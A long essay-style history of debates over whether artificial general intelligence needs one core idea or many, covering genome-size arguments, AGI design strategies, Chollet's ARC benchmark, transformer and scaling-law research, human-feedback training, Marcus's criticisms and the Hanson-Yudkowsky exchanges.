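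Michael Nielsen tightened the estimate in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. Nielsen assumed, for the sake of argument, that half the difference concerns the brain. That half, 125 million bits, corresponds to about 25 million English words, or 30 King James Bibles. This is an eighth of the storage Turing thought a machine would need to play the imitation game. A crude description of all 100 trillion connections in an adult brain would take about half a billion times as much. The genome therefore can't list the connections and must specify something more general, such as an architecture and rules for learning.

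Nielsen looked for evidence of whether those rules are simple and found some on both sides. In 2000 a team led by Mriganka Sur reported rerouting the signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed a disorderly version of the structures found in the visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to respond to lights, which suggests that different parts of the brain learn in a similar way. But the tests of the ferrets' vision were very rough. On the other side, all human cultures share many specific behaviours, and particular abilities depend on particular brain regions, in much the same places in everyone. Minsky took such facts as evidence for many separate mechanisms. Nielsen replied that one principle could lie behind all of them, as gravity lies behind the very different motions of comets and planets.

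The argument is good evidence that nobody has to specify an adult mind connection by connection, but much weaker evidence that intelligence comes from a single idea. Thirty Bibles' worth of dense instructions could describe thousands of unrelated mechanisms, so Minsky could accept every number in the argument. Nielsen doubted that anyone would find an intelligent program of a thousand lines or fewer, and expected that many powerful ideas would be necessary.

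The comparison with chimpanzees has a further weakness. A small change to a large program can have a large effect because of the code already there, and similarly, a few altered genes might just make the brain grow for longer. Nielsen acknowledged that the key to intelligence might lie mostly in what humans and chimpanzees share.

The 750 megabytes are also useless without a cell to read them and a body for the brain to grow in. A programmer using the same description would have to write a substitute for the cell and body, and nobody knows how long that program would be. A short description may also be hard to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first brains to human ones.

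The genome limits only what a person starts with. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) distinguishes the knowledge a species accumulates through evolution from the knowledge an individual gains in a lifetime. A discussion on the LessWrong forum, *mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, makes the same distinction for machines. The code that trains a network often contains far less information than the trained weights, which can take up terabytes.

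### One principle or many parts

Most AI researchers in the 2000s worked on narrower problems, but those who still wanted to build a general intelligence began to form their own field. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited the book that gave the field its name. About 40 people attended a workshop in 2006, and annual conferences began in 2008. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has kept an online guide to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence*, since 2007.

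Wang distinguishes three strategies for building AGI. A hybrid project develops separate abilities with whatever methods suit them and connects them afterwards, but the parts may not fit together. An integrated project designs the overall architecture first and then the modules, but its designers may divide the mind in the wrong places. A unified project starts with one technique and extends it, but the technique may not extend far enough.

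Wang chose the unified strategy. Wang's *Objective and Path* defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to the environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. AIXI also rests on a single principle, but it has unlimited resources, so by Wang's definition it leaves out the essential part of the problem. Wang's system, NARS, uses one logic for learning, planning and everything else. It attaches two numbers to each belief. If nine of ten observed ravens were black, the belief that ravens are black has a frequency of 9/10, or 0.9, and a confidence of 10/(10 + 1), or about 0.91. After a hundred ravens in the same proportion, the frequency is still 0.9 but the confidence is about 0.99. The confidence never reaches 1, because the next raven might be different. When time is short, NARS gives the best answer it has found so far.

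Goertzel and Pennachin preferred to combine approaches. In their introduction to *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, they sorted the attempts into eight families: symbolic, probabilistic, neural, evolutionary, artificial life, program search, embedded and integrative. They suspected that several of these had captured some aspect of the mind especially well, but they did not think one could build a module from each family and connect them. Their system, Novamente, needed a common way of representing knowledge, and they found that they had to reinvent most of the borrowed ideas to fit it. If they were right, an integrative design also depends on a unifying idea, the shared representation, and differs less from Wang's approach than the name "integrative" implies.

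Neither side convinced the other. In *What Is the Matter Here?*, their introduction to a 2012 volume on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel wrote that the field had no single widely accepted theory. The belief that intelligence is one problem, and that people could work on it directly, held the field together.

There is no good count of how many designs existed. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 45 projects and called this a lower bound because it relied on published information. A follow-up by Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) covered 72 projects across 37 countries, according to the publications page of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which issued both surveys. The institute attributed part of the increase to a better search when it announced the 2020 survey. Both surveys counted projects, and two projects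 can share a design, so there were presumably fewer designs than projects.

Pennachin and Goertzel warned that within ten years a different classification might seem more natural, and that AGI might come from methods unrelated to any in the book. They noted that neural networks had inspired relatively few direct attempts at general intelligence.

### Whether understanding has to come first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on the risks of advanced AI, thought most of these projects were avoiding the real problem. In a 2008 post, *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, he listed five popular plans:

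- estimate how fast the brain computes, buy a supercomputer that matches it, and run the best neural networks available;
- wait for the Internet to become complex enough;
- type in a vast number of common-sense facts;
- scan a brain and copy it;
- evolve an intelligence with an enormous amount of computing power.

All five, he wrote, allow people to believe that they can build an intelligence without knowing how intelligence works. He compared their supporters to alchemists, who memorised what various acids do without realising that they lacked chemistry. He argued that an observer's ignorance of how a neural network solves a problem can't be what makes the network succeed. People who know only that birds fly will have trouble building an aircraft until they have a concept of lift. He also wrote that nobody could predict whether a machine built in ignorance would do anything good.

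Yudkowsky conceded that understanding was not strictly necessary. Copying a brain or evolving an intelligence would work eventually, he said, though evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon. But he argued that working without insight is slow and unpleasant. In the comments, Robin Hanson, who was debating him about insights at the time, objected that some systems are just a mass of details to master. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in a reasonable time.

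David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, argued in a 2012 essay (abridged in Oxford Martin School, 2012) that AGI must be possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object, including a brain. Yet he thought the field had made no progress in sixty years because it had the wrong theory of knowledge.

Deutsch takes that theory from the philosopher Karl Popper. It holds that people gain knowledge by noticing a problem, guessing at an explanation, and then criticising the guess to try to eliminate its errors, not by extracting knowledge from experience. Deutsch argues that the ability to create new explanations distinguishes people from apes and from existing programs. He compares thinking of an AGI as a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas to trying to cure infections by balancing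 the bodily humours. He concludes that developing AGI is a problem in philosophy, not in computer science or neurophysiology.

Deutsch also compared people with chimpanzees, arguing that people can create explanations and apes can't, so the information for this ability must lie in the small genetic difference between them. He inferred that a single idea might be all that is missing, though "it will have to be one of the best ideas ever". Nielsen started from the same difference but expected many ideas, and the number of base pairs that differ doesn't show which of them is right.

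An obvious objection to Yudkowsky and Deutsch is that evolution, without any theory of knowledge, produced people who create explanations. Deutsch could reply that evolution itself works by variation and the elimination of errors, much as Popper describes. But he would then be giving up the claim that somebody must understand the process before it can work, and his reply would not rule out that another kind of trial and error, such as reinforcement learning, could do the same.

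Machine learning makes the reply more practical because gradient descent can search far more efficiently than evolution. Evolution gets essentially one measure from each organism, how well it survived and reproduced. Gradient descent gets a correction for every weight from each batch of examples, so it does not need Yudkowsky's Moon-sized computer. The people who built language models did not have to understand grammar first. Their approach was closest to the plan on Yudkowsky's list that used a supercomputer and neural networks. He expected two of the five plans to work, and this was not one of them.

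This weakens the case that understanding has to come first, but it does not affect Yudkowsky's point about safety. It also can't show that training will produce every ability, and Deutsch could still argue that creating explanations is the exception. Deutsch has since accepted a test that does not depend on how the machine was made. He spoke with Sam Altman on September 24, 2025, at an event described in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman proposed a future GPT-8 that solves quantum gravity and can explain why it chose that problem and how it reached the answer. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch agreed this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. If a language model could pass this test, the philosophical advance would not have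 been a prerequisite.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

By 2019 neural networks had beaten the best human players at Go and several video games, usually after far more practice than any person could have. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, thought that such victories measured the wrong thing. A developer can buy almost any amount of skill at a fixed task with enough data, or by building the knowledge in by hand. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some detail, the formula is

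intelligence = average, over a range of tasks, of generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty measures how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. The units come from program lengths, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that two systems reach the same level at a new game of difficulty 100, and both start with 50 units of prior knowledge. The one that needs 50 units of experience scores 100 ÷ (50 + 50) = 1, and the one that needs 4,950 scores 100 ÷ (50 + 4,950) = 0.02.

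Legg and Hutter's formula does not penalize an agent for built-in knowledge, whereas Chollet's divides by that knowledge. Under Chollet's, an agent that starts with more knowledge therefore scores lower for the same performance. Deep Blue scores badly on Legg and Hutter's measure because it plays only chess, and on Chollet's because IBM's engineers supplied so much of its knowledge.

A fair comparison between people and machines needs tasks on which both start with similar knowledge. Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 visual puzzles, for this purpose. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, usually three, in which the same rule turns the left grid into the right one. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right within three attempts. In a typical puzzle, the left grids might contain green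 outlines, some closed and some with a gap. The right grids are the same except that the inside of each closed outline is yellow. A person sees this rule at once without having been taught it.

Chollet gave each puzzle its own rule and kept 200 of them private, so that memorising answers would not help. The puzzles use no words and rely only on what psychologists think people know from birth or very early childhood: that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, and some basic counting and geometry. McCarthy had also suggested the first of these.

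The definition sets a target but leaves open how many ideas it would take to reach it. Chollet sketched one kind of solver, which would write candidate programs in a small language for manipulating grids, run each on the examples and keep one that fits them. This is close to Newell and Simon's heuristic search, applied to programs instead of chess moves. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of later attempts, found that strong systems often combined a search for programs with further training on the puzzle at hand. It also found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency, which supports Chollet's view that accuracy alone is a poor measure.

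*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, treats efficiency at learning as just one manifestation of a broader notion of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that ARC may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. A system could know more than an educated adult and still score near zero, or know less and score high. Nor would a high score show that a system could run a business or look after a child.

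ARC's designers have revised the test as programs improved. Some systems beat the original puzzles by using large amounts of compute, so the designers made the second version harder to solve that way. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of its private puzzles, a figure that AI models far exceeded in 2026. The third version replaces the grids' worked examples with small interactive worlds whose rules and goals the player has to discover. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by comparing the number of moves a player needs in an unfamiliar world with the number people need. Thinking time does not count, so a system that calculates for an hour before each move can score as well as one that moves immediately.

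## One training recipe takes over the field, 2012–2024

The methods that took over AI after 2012 drew little on any definition of intelligence. In 2010, researchers in image recognition, speech, translation and games mostly used different techniques, each relying heavily on knowledge specific to its subject. By 2024, nearly all of them were training large neural networks by gradient descent, and many of those networks were transformers.

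### Image recognition, 2012

Vision researchers used to write programs that picked out features of a photograph, such as edges and corners, and then train a fairly simple classifier on those features. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto let a neural network learn its own features from the pixels. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017 reprint) describes a network of 60 million parameters that learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. The researchers entered a version of it, now called AlexNet, in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. With five guesses per photograph, AlexNet missed the right category 15.3% of the time and the runner-up 26.2%, according to an online summary, *ImageNet classification with deep convolutional neural networks*. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton later credited the result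 with the rapid adoption of deep learning (neural networks with many layers) in computer vision.

AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design from the 1980s that applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so what it learns about ears in one corner also works in the others. The main change was that the team had far more labelled photographs than earlier researchers, and two graphics cards, made for video games, that could do many multiplications at once.

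### The transformer, 2017

Text posed a different problem, because the meaning of a word can depend on another word much earlier. The usual design was the recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size. The summary tends to lose information about early words. The network also can't start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, so it can't make full use of a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once. The review *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017) identifies this sequential processing as a bottleneck.

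Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the running summary. In the form of their design that language models use, each word draws directly on the words before it, through an operation called attention:

1. For every word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query (what the word is looking for), a key (what other words can match it on) and a value (the information it passes on).
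2. To update a word, the network compares its query with the key of each earlier word by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A high total means a good match.
3. It turns these scores into weights that add up to 1: weight = e^score ÷ sum of all the e^scores.
4. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

In the words "Ann filled the kettle before she", the scores for "she" might be 3 for "Ann" and 1 for "kettle" (these figures are invented). Ignoring the other words, the weights are 20.1 ÷ (20.1 + 2.7) = 0.88 and 0.12, so the network updates "she" mostly with information about Ann. The calculation would be the same if "Ann" had appeared a thousand words earlier. During training, the network can work on every word of a passage at once. Gradient descent finds the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values, so nobody has to write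 a rule about pronouns.

Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer for translation. It set a record for English to French after three and a half days of training on eight chips, a small fraction of the computation used to train the best earlier systems. Within a few years, other researchers were using it on images too.

### Scaling laws and GPT-3

OpenAI trained transformers only to predict the next word. Dario Amodei, who worked there and now runs Anthropic, described the early results in Patel's 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. GPT-1, trained on a narrow range of mostly literary text, did not generalise well to other kinds of text, but GPT-2, trained on pages from across the web, did. Given the sizes and prices of some houses, GPT-2 could continue the pattern, roughly carrying out a statistical method that nobody had taught it.

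Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, then measured how the loss depends on scale. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with enough data,

loss = (constant ÷ number of parameters)^0.076

Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. Ten times as much compute, spent in the best way, multiplies it by about 0.89. The compute trend held over more than seven powers of ten. The layout of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

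A formula like this can't hold forever, since it would eventually bring the loss to almost nothing. Text is partly unpredictable, and no amount of training will tell a program which colour a stranger is about to name. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore used a formula with a floor:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data, where a token is a word or part of a word. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. The second term is the penalty for a limited network, and the third is the penalty for limited data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the five constants and got

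loss = 1.817 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.366

Each row of this table needs about a hundred times the compute of the row above:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.96 |

The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.40 and the second by only 0.18.

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Its loss was roughly what the scaling law had predicted. The law had not predicted that GPT-3 could pick up a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples typed in by the user, with no change to its weights. In Patel's 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Amodei said that developers can sometimes predict the loss to several significant figures, but that it is very hard to predict when a model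 will learn arithmetic or programming. He compared the difference to that between forecasting the climate and forecasting the weather on a particular day.

### The Chinchilla correction

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide extra compute between a larger network and more data. They advised developers with ten times the compute to make the network about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Other developers followed the same general approach and trained most of the largest models on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

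Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models to check this advice and found that size and data should grow equally. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a network about 3.2 times larger on 3.2 times as much data, at a ratio of roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They gave two reasons for the earlier mistake. Developers normally shrink the step size of gradient descent over a planned length of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same plan for every run, so the losses they read partway through were higher than if the plan had ended there. Most of their networks were also very small. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, mention a third reason found by later researchers, which is that the original count left out some of the parameters.

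To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The re-estimated formula gives

Gopher: 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132 ≈ 2.00

Chinchilla: 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

The smaller network raises Chinchilla's loss by 0.03, and the extra data lowers it by almost 0.06. The net effect is to raise the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token only from about 13.5% to 13.9%. But on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla appeared. Some of the improvement came from a better version of gradient descent, which the team had also adopted.

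The correction has held up, although one of the three methods behind it contained an error. Besiroglu and colleagues found that this method's published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter because the program that fitted them had stopped too early. With that fixed, all three methods agree on about 20. Developers have since trained many models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller network costs less to run.

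For two years, some of the world's best-equipped laboratories built networks that were several times too large. They found the mistake by measuring and corrected it without a better theory of intelligence.

### Human feedback

GPT-3 continued whatever text it received. If a user typed a question, the model might answer it or add more questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI addressed this in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. They first had people write good responses to sample requests and trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. The model then produced several responses to each request, people ranked them, and the researchers trained a second network to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the model to produce responses that the second network scored highly.

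People preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The small model's knowledge was easier to use, though no more extensive than GPT-3's. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a similar method and released it in November 2022.

### Those who saw the route early

A few people had argued before most of this happened that the field already had the main ideas. In 2017 Amodei wrote a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" and showed it to a few colleagues. It held that clever new methods matter very little and that only a few things matter much. In 2026 he recalled seven:

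- the amount of compute;
- the quantity of data;
- the quality and breadth of the data;
- how long training lasts;
- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next word or reaching a goal;
- two conditions that keep the calculation numerically stable.

Amodei's account in 2023 differed slightly. It included the network's size and what he called symmetries, meaning that the design has to suit the structure of the data, as convolution suits images. He had forgotten the seventh item and said the list could as easily have had five or nine. He had not yet published the memo, so outsiders could rely only on his recollections.

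Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, reached a similar view from the history of the field. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) recounts how chess programs built on human understanding lost to programs that relied on massive search. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Each time, building in knowledge helped at first but later held back progress, while computers kept getting cheaper. Sutton argued that researchers should build only general methods that improve with more compute, namely search and learning. He agreed with Minsky that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, but concluded that people should stop trying to write them down.

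Sutton chose his own examples, and four are too few to establish a law. A later study used language models to rate twenty years of abstracts from the main computer vision conference and found "a strong adherence" to his principles, according to the encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson*. The blog New Savanna quotes a researcher who spent months at Oxford designing network structures for vision, until a simple system trained with far more compute beat them in early 2021. The researcher then discovered that the roboticist Hans Moravec had argued for the importance of raw computing power in 1976. Sutton's essay does not single out language models, however, and he is sceptical of them.

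Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the fullest case in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which tried to explain why predicting text should lead to intelligence. A program that knows nothing needs 8 bits of information to specify each character. Knowing letter frequencies reduces this to about 5, knowing spelling to 3 or 4, and knowing which words go together to just under 3. At about 2 bits, sentences start to make sense, and further gains are tiny. If a text says that Janelle eats ice cream because she likes sweet things, a program that can only guess between "he" and "she" gets at most one letter wrong, and fixing this improves the average by less than 0.02 bits per character. People manage about 0.7 bits on the same task. Branwen argued that the last few tenths of a bit contain nearly everything we call thinking, such as remembering who has died or knowing that ice cream in a freezer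 will freeze rather than melt.

Branwen admitted that this had long seemed like a magic trick, much like AIXI, which can solve everything in theory but can't be run in practice. The necessary text might not exist, or the network might have to be impossibly large. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because it was far larger than any earlier network and performance was still improving along the same curve.

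Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that scales, they can train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will follow. On Branwen's account, DeepMind, one of the leading laboratories, held a weak version that relied on many ideas. It agreed that AGI would need enormous compute, but expected to invent separate parts one at a time, roughly like those of a mammal's brain, and scale each of them. In a follow-up with later notes, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen describes how this position lost support. The popularity of ChatGPT alarmed Google, which merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory and told it to concentrate on a rival language model, Gemini. DeepMind dropped its work on Gato, a single network that could chat, play games and control a robot arm.

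The route was less obvious at the time than it looks now. Amodei says that when he saw the first scaling results in 2019, he gave them about a 50% chance of leading where he hoped. In 2020 he wondered whether reinforcement learning might be a better use of compute than larger models. Branwen knew of no one who had made numerical predictions of what GPT-3 would do.

### Whether this is one core idea

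The recipe is to train a large network on broad data, by gradient descent, towards an objective it can keep improving on. Most of GPT-3's abilities came from this recipe, in the sense that nobody programmed them separately. The recipe meets the definition of a core idea better than Newell and Simon's hypothesis or Minsky's society of mind did, and unlike AIXI, it can be run on real computers.

The transformer is the main difficulty for the idea that a single recipe was enough. Amodei thinks a better design removes an obstacle. On this view, recurrent networks blocked information from far back in the input, and the transformer let it through. Branwen thought that recurrent networks would probably have worked too, at greater cost. But Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, and they attribute most of the efficiency gains they could account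 for to the switch from recurrent networks to transformers. If they are right, a recurrent GPT-3 might have cost more than anyone would pay, and the recipe needs a second idea to be practical.

The recipe is also vague about the objective. Next-word prediction, human rankings and checkable mathematics problems all qualify, and when a system fails, a supporter can blame a poor objective or narrow data. Newell and Simon's claim of sufficiency had the same weakness. But the big blob hypothesis does imply that researchers will not need a separate, specially designed method for reasoning. Some researchers were working on such methods in 2017, and by 2024 the best reasoning programs were language models with extra reinforcement learning.

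This recipe therefore seems to count as one core idea about how to produce intelligence, provided somebody supplies a suitable design and objective. It explains almost nothing about what intelligence is. Amodei said "I think the truth is that we still don't know" when he was asked in 2023 why scaling works.

### Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus was the most persistent critic. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he wrote that neural networks need far too much data, transfer poorly to unfamiliar situations, have no natural way to represent nested structure, do not distinguish causes from correlations, and can't be fully trusted. He wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among several and combine it with symbols and rules. Like McCarthy, he thought children start with some grasp of objects, places and causes, and that machines should too.

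Marcus also disputed the evidence for learning from nothing, pointing out that people had built a search procedure into DeepMind's supposedly self-taught Go programs. Convolution is built-in knowledge too. This is a good objection to the idea of a blank slate, but a weaker one against Sutton, who explicitly recommended building in search. Given enough data, transformers have since matched convolutional networks on images without using convolution, so training could replace at least that piece of built-in structure.

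Marcus illustrated his case with failures. In early 2020 he told GPT-2 that there were six frogs on a log, that two left and three joined, and asked how many there were. It answered seventeen. Later that year he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 the openings of stories to complete. In one, a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and died. In another, a lawyer's suit is stained, but the lawyer has a clean and stylish bathing suit. GPT-3 wrote that the lawyer wore the bathing suit to court.

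Later models trained by the same recipe get such questions right, although their developers did not add components for these specific problems, such as a list of poisons. Published examples can end up in the training data, so a correct answer to the original wording proves little, but later models also handle new stories of the same kind. In March 2022 Marcus suggested in his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that scaling might already be close to diminishing returns. GPT-4 came out a year later and did much better than its predecessors on nearly every test.

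Two of Marcus's complaints lasted longer. Language models still invented facts and needed far more data than people do. Amodei estimated that a person hears or reads hundreds of millions of words by the age of 18, while models train on hundreds of billions to trillions. He called this a mystery but did not think it mattered as long as the models kept improving. Marcus was right about several weaknesses of the systems he examined, but his further claim that only built-in structure would fix them held up poorly on his own examples.

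### Measurements of narrowing

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A Narrowing of AI Research?*, used software to sort AI papers by topic, then measured how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how much the topics differed. They found that topic diversity had stopped growing in the years before 2020. Papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic ones, concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and compute, and were more influential.

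Companies also became more important in AI research. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report that the share of leading AI conference papers with at least one company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

These figures cover papers up to 2020 and models up to 2021, so they miss the period after ChatGPT, for which the evidence is less systematic. Branwen wrote in 2022 that whole subfields had more or less died. One of them had tried to automate the search for better network layouts, but enlarging a standard model turned out to be a better use of the compute. Branwen still believed that scaling was a minority view among researchers, many of whom were hostile to it. The largest systems may have converged much faster than the field as a whole.

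Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can win because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Researchers had the main methods for training deep networks by the end of the 1980s, but they lacked cheap chips that could do the multiplications in parallel. Demand for better video games later led to such chips. The transformer fits her account, since its designers removed the part of earlier networks that could not run in parallel. But hardware does not seem to fully explain the transformer's success. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with recurrent networks at equal numbers of calculations, so running faster on parallel chips gave no advantage, and the transformers still did better. The networks tested were small, with at most 29 million parameters.

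Whether narrowing does harm is still a matter of judgement. Klinger and colleagues thought their results justified policies to prevent premature narrowing. Hassani (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Monism*, compares a single dominant method to a single crop, which does well in the conditions it was grown for and may fail completely in others. Hassani does not measure the damage, and doing so would probably require knowing what the neglected approaches would have achieved with the same money. Hassani also mentions a benefit of narrowing, that a method from one subject can quickly help another, as when designs developed for language improved protein structure prediction.

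The history of neural networks is some evidence that neglecting an unfashionable approach can be a mistake. Neural networks were unfashionable for decades, and a small number of researchers kept working on them until the necessary data and chips became available.

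## Few large insights or many small ones, 1998–2025

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued about how many insights AI needs since at least September 1998, when they discussed it on a mailing list. Hanson wrote that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, somebody should be able to write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was very far from true, so he concluded that progress depends on many small insights, which take years of reading and experience to pick up.

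Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, answered with the example of general relativity. Its central insight is that gravity is not a force but a curvature of space-time, and that an object in free fall follows a straight line through it. That insight fits in two sentences but takes years to understand. Yudkowsky denied that this makes general relativity a collection of small insights. He called it one big insight into science, a complicated structure that contains insights of every size. He also summarized five ideas from AI in one sentence each. In his summary, neural networks capture a pattern in many small trainable elements instead of having someone program it explicitly.

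The physics example shows that how much an insight contributes is different from how much a person has to know to use it. The central operation of the transformer can be described on one page, but someone who had read only that page could not train a large language model. Hanson was right that expertise in AI consists of many small things, but that could be true even if one large idea had made most of the progress possible.

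Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about Douglas Lenat's work. Before Cyc, his hand-written store of common-sense facts, Lenat had built EURISKO, a program that could use its rules of thumb to improve those same rules. Yudkowsky counted EURISKO as a big win from a big insight. Hanson pointed out that Lenat himself had concluded from it that researchers had already found most of the big wins and now needed to collect small pieces of knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that Lenat was wrong and that Cyc had failed all its major goals.

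Yudkowsky expected breakthroughs separated by long periods of slow improvement. In support, he quoted a news item about a theory that evolutionary adaptation needs a few major mutations and many more minor ones. But Hanson could have accepted that pattern too. If a field has three large insights and three thousand small ones, most of its insights are small, which fits Hanson's view, though either group could account for most of the progress. The relevant measure is the share of total progress that comes from the largest advances, which is roughly what Hanson later meant by lumpiness.

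### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject on a blog in late 2008, in posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They mainly debated whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world within weeks. The size of insights mattered to that question because a team that found one very large insight might get far ahead of everyone else.

One of Hanson's historical cases was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have traveled forward in time and seen modern tools demonstrated. Most tools, he wrote, need thousands of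 small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the main difference between Engelbart's team and an AI was that an AI's improvements would feed back into the AI itself.

In the post *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson wrote that creating human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture was "pure fantasy". He compared minds to cells, ecosystems and developed economies, which need a lot of good content as well as a good structure. Yudkowsky asked whether human babies don't also get raw data. Hanson agreed, but said that a baby's genes also guide what sort of patterns it looks for, and that adults direct its attention and tell it things. In his view, an AI would have to find a way to inherit large parts of what humanity had already worked out.

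Hanson thought Cyc might be a start. In *I Heart Cyc*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he defended Lenat's view that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and that researchers overrate architecture. He expected that if knowledge mattered that much, serious AI projects would import Cyc's facts. One commenter asked whether anyone imagined an AI that would ignore such databases and learn directly from Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web. Hanson expected AIs that could use Cyc to be feasible well before AIs that could use random human writing.

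Researchers took the commenter's route with large language models. GPT-3 was a general architecture trained on raw text, and it was much closer to what Hanson had called a fantasy than to Cyc. But the text contained a large part of what people have worked out and written down, so Hanson was right that inherited content mattered but wrong about how a machine would get it. Yudkowsky was also partly wrong, since he had expected a more deliberate design, with the principles of good reasoning built in from the start.

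Hanson made his clearest case against a theory of intelligence in *Is The City-ularity Near?*, an Overcoming Bias post from February 2010. It cites an estimate that the land in the New York area, excluding buildings, was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002. Most of that value comes from how the city is organised, which nobody understands deeply. Hanson imagined experts who discover a mathematical theory of cities and design one so good that everybody moves there. He thought few people expect this, because a city works well mostly by getting many details right. He held that minds are similar, since their parts depend on one another too closely for anyone to redesign them completely.

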